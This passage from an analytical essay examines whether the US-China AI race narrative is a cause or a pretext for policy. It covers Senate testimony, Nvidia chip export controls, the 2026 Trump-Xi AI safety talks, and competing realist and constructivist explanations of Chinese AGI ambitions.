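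Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the AI industry's influence in six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach grouped passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, told senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

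The study shows that witnesses and senators talked alike, but it offers weaker evidence of who influenced whom. One of its examples of inevitability is the remark that the AI genie is out of the bottle, an image Senator Cory Booker used at the first hearing and Dally used at the third.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, published by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2019, reports an experiment on how arguments about an arms race with China affect public opinion. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, participants were randomly assigned to read either no argument or one of three: a nationalist case for staying ahead, a warning about the dangers of racing, or an appeal to common humanity. They were then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. People who had read the warning favoured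 cooperation over investment. In the other groups, including the one that read the nationalist case, support for the two was about equal, and many people wanted both.

A short nationalist message in a survey did not turn the public against cooperation. That result may not apply to the officials who wrote the chip controls and the Action Plan, because reading one paragraph is much weaker exposure than years of briefings and lobbying.

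### Cause or pretext

Biden's officials used the race story to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while Trump's have used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A rule issued the next month had the government review such exports case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The reversal was incomplete, since the Action Plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and wider limits on chipmaking equipment.

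The two administrations disagreed about where the race ends, so the race story may not be a pretext even though it can justify both selling chips and withholding them. Many of Biden's officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, which would make every chip sold to China dangerous. Sacks thought that winning meant a world running on American technology, which would make a Chinese customer for Nvidia a small victory. If the officials meant what they said, their ideas of what winning meant shaped policy more than the word "race" did.

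Commercial interest could also explain the change. Nvidia wanted to sell chips abroad and had long called the controls misguided. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes the change to Washington's failure to specify which weapons or uses the controls were meant to prevent, which left it with no firm standard to apply when the debate turned to industry and diplomacy.

The case that the race story is a pretext is stronger on regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven rules. Trump has argued that America should avoid heavy rules because China has none. Gupta and Trump describe China in opposite ways but reach the same conclusion about American law, as one would expect if they had started from that conclusion. Technology companies also have a reason to resist regulation whether or not China is racing.

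A realist would say the story hardly matters, because the United States would have tried to hold back a rising China anyway. Good evidence supports this view. Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and acted against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei before the AI chip controls existed. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, traces the technological competition to the two countries' different preferences for the world order. This explanation is structural but not purely neorealist, because preferences about order are ideas, not material capabilities.

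The opposing explanation starts from how Americans see their country's role. A comparison of national AI narratives, summarised by the British International Studies Association, found that the American narrative centres on keeping the lead in AI to preserve global leadership and military superiority. In Wendt's terms, a state that identifies itself as the leader acquires an interest in staying ahead and will see another country's progress as a threat, even if that country has other aims.

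China's rise explains why Washington wanted an advantage better than it explains the policies Washington chose. Trump loosened the chip rules while Chinese AI was improving, and a realist could defend either restricting sales because they strengthen a rival or allowing them because they keep it dependent. The race story may have determined which technology officials cared about most and how urgently they acted. Biggs proposed asking what would have happened under a different belief. If officials had not believed that AI would decide the contest, some limits on Chinese technology still look likely, but limits aimed so precisely at computing power for AI look less likely.

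The chip controls are also the hardest policy to dismiss as a cover for business interests, because they cost Nvidia and other American companies sales. Many of their supporters clearly believed in the danger. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises American strategy but accepts that the concerns behind it are genuine and the competition is real. People who believe in the danger can point to China's stated ambitions, the chip smuggling that a House committee examined in April 2026, and the shrinking American lead. Abiri cites figures showing the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He takes this as proof that deregulation cannot secure a lasting lead, but someone who fears losing could see the same figures as a reason to move faster.

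A sincere belief in the race story can still be false. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect that some people believe the story while others inflate the threat. They also think the looser chip rules show that Washington has not raced consistently. Whether the story is self-fulfilling depends less on the motives of the people telling it than on its effect on decision-makers. A company may use China as a pretext and still persuade an official who would otherwise have said no.

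### Guardrails and the race in late 2026

On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ChinaTechNews's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. In November he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and said he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he said regulation must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

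The shift was mostly in tone, since Trump had said in September that "we can put guardrails". In both months he treated China as the limit on how far American rules could go. He did not say how much of its lead the United States could safely give up, so that limit could allow a good deal of regulation or almost none.

Trump's dealings with China were less one-sided than his language. In September he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In mid-November his administration moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Within days he met Xi in Shenzhen, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed that people should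 always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, while his own chip controls were in force, Biden had reached a narrower agreement with Xi that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

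## How China reads American policy and whether it is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the AI race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important respects still was one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thought the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West. If he is right, the story was false when Americans began telling it, and whether it is now coming true depends on how China's government has responded.

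Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 paper that warned about race narratives and the 2026 history of American lobbying, so the three works do not independently confirm one another. In 2018 he and Cave accepted that talk of a race reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's. In *AGI*, a 2019 talk on racing and cooperation, he quoted China's aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. His later argument is consistent with this only if competing to lead in AI differs from racing to reach AGI and lasting dominance. China has openly sought to lead in AI since 2017, so the dispute is over whether it is also racing to reach AGI.

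### Signs that China is not racing to AGI

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close. In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched leading Western ones. Beijing put more effort into getting businesses to use AI, whereas a government intent on reaching AGI first might have invested heavily in those companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI.

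The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive plan for AI. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to spread AI through industry, and its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and ease demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed to any one approach. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses. A Chinese executive who promises AGI may therefore mean something different from what Sam Altman means.

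Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project. But private companies own the big American data centres too, so by the same test the US government is not racing either.

Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Zhipu is small, so this comparison may exaggerate the gap, but there is also a gap between larger companies. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited reports that Alibaba would spend more on AI than the $50 billion it had planned, and that the big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone. In Brookings' *China is running multiple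 AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

### Ambition and capacity

Researchers at CSET agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but they deny that it has lost interest in AGI. They also think American companies have focused too narrowly on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, believe a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A country that followed their advice might spend less on giant data centres and more on robots while still trying to reach AGI first. This weakens the argument that China's lower spending shows it is not racing.

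The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Their aims are not necessarily the government's, but Amadori and colleagues also report that the government announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics. Wong noted in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025) that Xi Jinping called on the country in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though Xi did not name the United States.

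Chinese talk of superintelligence is harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite contrary evidence from an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to discuss superintelligence. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. But "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so Chinese officials who use it with Americans are not necessarily announcing a new goal.

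China also has much less computing power to race with. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's computing power for AI, and Chinese companies around 10%.

American export controls are meant to cause this kind of chip shortage, so the shortage cannot show that China does not want to race. China could be trying as hard as it can and still be behind. How it allocates the chips it has is better evidence of what it wants, and it does not seem to be concentrating them on a single attempt at AGI.

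Much of this evidence describes China in 2025, when its advisers doubted that AGI was near. AI has improved a great deal since then, and those advances could change the advisers' minds regardless of what Americans say about a race.

### How the two governments describe the competition

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares 81 official documents that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each government's strategies and reports as a story and examines its setting, characters and plot.

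In the Chinese story, AI is a historic opportunity for national development and "rejuvenation". The United States appears, mostly by implication, as the leader that China must catch and then overtake, and China becomes an AI superpower by 2030. Economic and social change matter more than military uses, at least in China's public documents. Chinese officials also stress the need to avoid international isolation, partly through partnerships with poorer countries. The American story is more confrontational, with China as the main threat. The EU is content to be one leader among several and offers trustworthy AI as its speciality.

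All three governments regard competition over AI as unavoidable. Americans are therefore not alone in believing in a contest, though Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about AGI may still be right. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues suggest that the desire for status helps drive the competition, because governments value recognition as a leader in AI apart from any wealth or security it brings. The researchers expect the worst confrontations over chips, data and computing power, and fewer over research, where the countries depend on one another. The title of an earlier article by Schmid, Lambach and colleagues, *Arms race or innovation race?* (2025), draws a useful distinction, since two countries can compete to invent and sell AI without building up weapons against each other.

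The document comparison cannot show that one government's narrative changed another's behavior. The period it covers ends less than a year after the first big chip controls and two years before Trump's Action Plan.

### Responses to American measures

China's response to chip controls is much easier to see than its response to speeches. Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that regulation has split AI chip production into two separate systems. China now makes its own AI chips instead of having Taiwan's TSMC make them. Huawei's Ascend chips already run DeepSeek's models for users, but this does not show that they can train a leading model, which is a separate and much more demanding task.

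Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from relying on American chips that they could still buy. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) predicted that China would ban government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency. Beijing's conduct makes more sense if it mainly fears that Washington could cut off the supply than if it is racing to AGI, because a racing government would want the best chips it could get immediately.

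China wanted its own chip industry before the US export controls of 2022, but the controls changed the incentives for Chinese companies. While these companies could freely buy Nvidia's better chips, they had little commercial reason to choose Huawei's. Without the controls, China would probably still have subsidised domestic chips, but its best AI companies would have had less reason to help make them work.

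American measures intended to win a race have therefore made China compete harder, at least over chips. This did not require Chinese leaders to believe American claims about AGI. But a country may want its own chips simply to protect itself from sanctions. By the definition in *Against racing to AGI*, that is not a race to AGI, because the main motive is not to get there first.

The measures have also reduced contact between the two countries on safety. Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025 and proposed international cooperation. As Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China, the institutes' international network does not include Chinese institutions, and the US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Chinese AI leaders have reportedly been warned not to visit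 the United States, in case Americans press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which Washington tightens its controls and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. In The Cairo Review, Triolo also warns that the American approach could trigger a conflict. Both warnings concern American conduct, so the danger would remain if officials stopped using the word "race" but kept the controls.

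### Responses to American words

There is little evidence that American words alone have changed Chinese policy. The best example comes from Samm Sacks of New America, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

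The remark matches what critics of the race story fear, that hostile language will weaken the people on the other side who favour restraint. But it is a single remark, reported by an American who questions the race framing, and the speaker complained that the argument had become harder to make, not that it had been lost. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI and called for global solidarity in keeping it safe.

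Hostile language did not prevent official talks either. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within days there were reports that the two governments were considering formal discussions on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips in which Bessent boasted that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States could not lose "the AI arms race".

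The discussions nevertheless led to the alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. In November Bessent announced a wider dialogue on "superintelligence", in which the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

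In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American chip curbs would test the improved relations.

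Xi's appeal is weak evidence of his intentions. A country that is behind benefits if the one ahead slows down, and, as Copeland points out, an aggressive state may pose as a peaceful one. A sacrifice on Gorbachev's scale would be better evidence, but neither man gave up much in what they agreed in Shenzhen. The talks do show that two governments can describe AI as a race, or at least as a competition, and still cooperate on some of its dangers.

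### Three explanations of the competition

The race story is one possible cause of the competition over AI. The others are the material stakes (the power AI could give a state) and the profits companies hope to make. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The race story | Chinese policy hardens after hostile American statements, even when American measures and the technology have not changed |
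| The material stakes | Both governments compete harder as AI becomes more powerful, whatever either of them says |
| Company profits | American companies race one another even if China falls far behind, and mention China when they want something from Washington |

The case for the material stakes is strongest if AI will soon do most AI research. Amadori and colleagues call this argument the "dominance doctrine". Better AI would then build better AI, so a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader could use its AI to design new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating or missile defences that block its nuclear weapons. It could then disarm every rival with little loss to itself. A government that gives this even a modest chance has a reason to race against even a friendly country, because it cannot know who will govern that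 country by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

Realists can make their argument without assuming AGI, because AI that only made factories and armies more efficient would still shift power between states, and each state would want more of it. China's 2017 plan fits this view, since it came before most American talk of a race with China. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* suggests that fear of losing to the Americans motivated the plan. If so, Beijing was reacting to American progress in AI rather than to American stories about China.

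Critics of the dominance doctrine deny that the race has a finish line. An article in Lawfare argues that military AI will keep improving with no fixed end, and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind American ones to follow them to superintelligence, so an American lead would have to be decisive immediately to matter much. These are good objections to the idea of a single decisive victory, but they don't apply to ordinary competition for power.

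Constructivists instead reply that governments have to decide what the stakes are. American officials have often treated AI as a decisive weapon, like the atomic bomb. China's main economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials in both countries can read much of the same research, so the technology alone does not explain why they have reached different conclusions about what they are competing for.

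A realist can answer that China's weaker position explains its restraint. China has fewer advanced chips and less money to risk, so a bet on AGI would make little sense, while its strong industries give it a good reason to spread AI through the economy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains Chinese strategy in much the same way. If China gained better access to chips, its response would help decide between the realist and constructivist views. If it then began a drive for AGI, its earlier restraint probably came from weakness. If it used the extra chips mainly in factories and services, its ideas about AI probably matter in their own right.

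Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of China to justify it. This view has some support, because the companies keep building even though their Chinese competitors have only a fraction of their computing power. Someone who believes that the first to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage could reply that no lead is large enough. Profit also does not explain the chip controls, which cost American companies sales.

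A few observations fit only one of the three explanations. The complaint in Shanghai supports the race story, because the speaker objected to a sentence in the Action Plan rather than a sanction. China's 2017 ambition to lead the world fits the material stakes, because it was a state plan that predates most of the American story. The contest between American companies for researchers and customers fits the pursuit of profit, and would continue even if China had no AI industry. China's drive to make its own chips is the clearest response to American policy, but it fits both the story and the stakes, because either could have led Washington to impose the controls.
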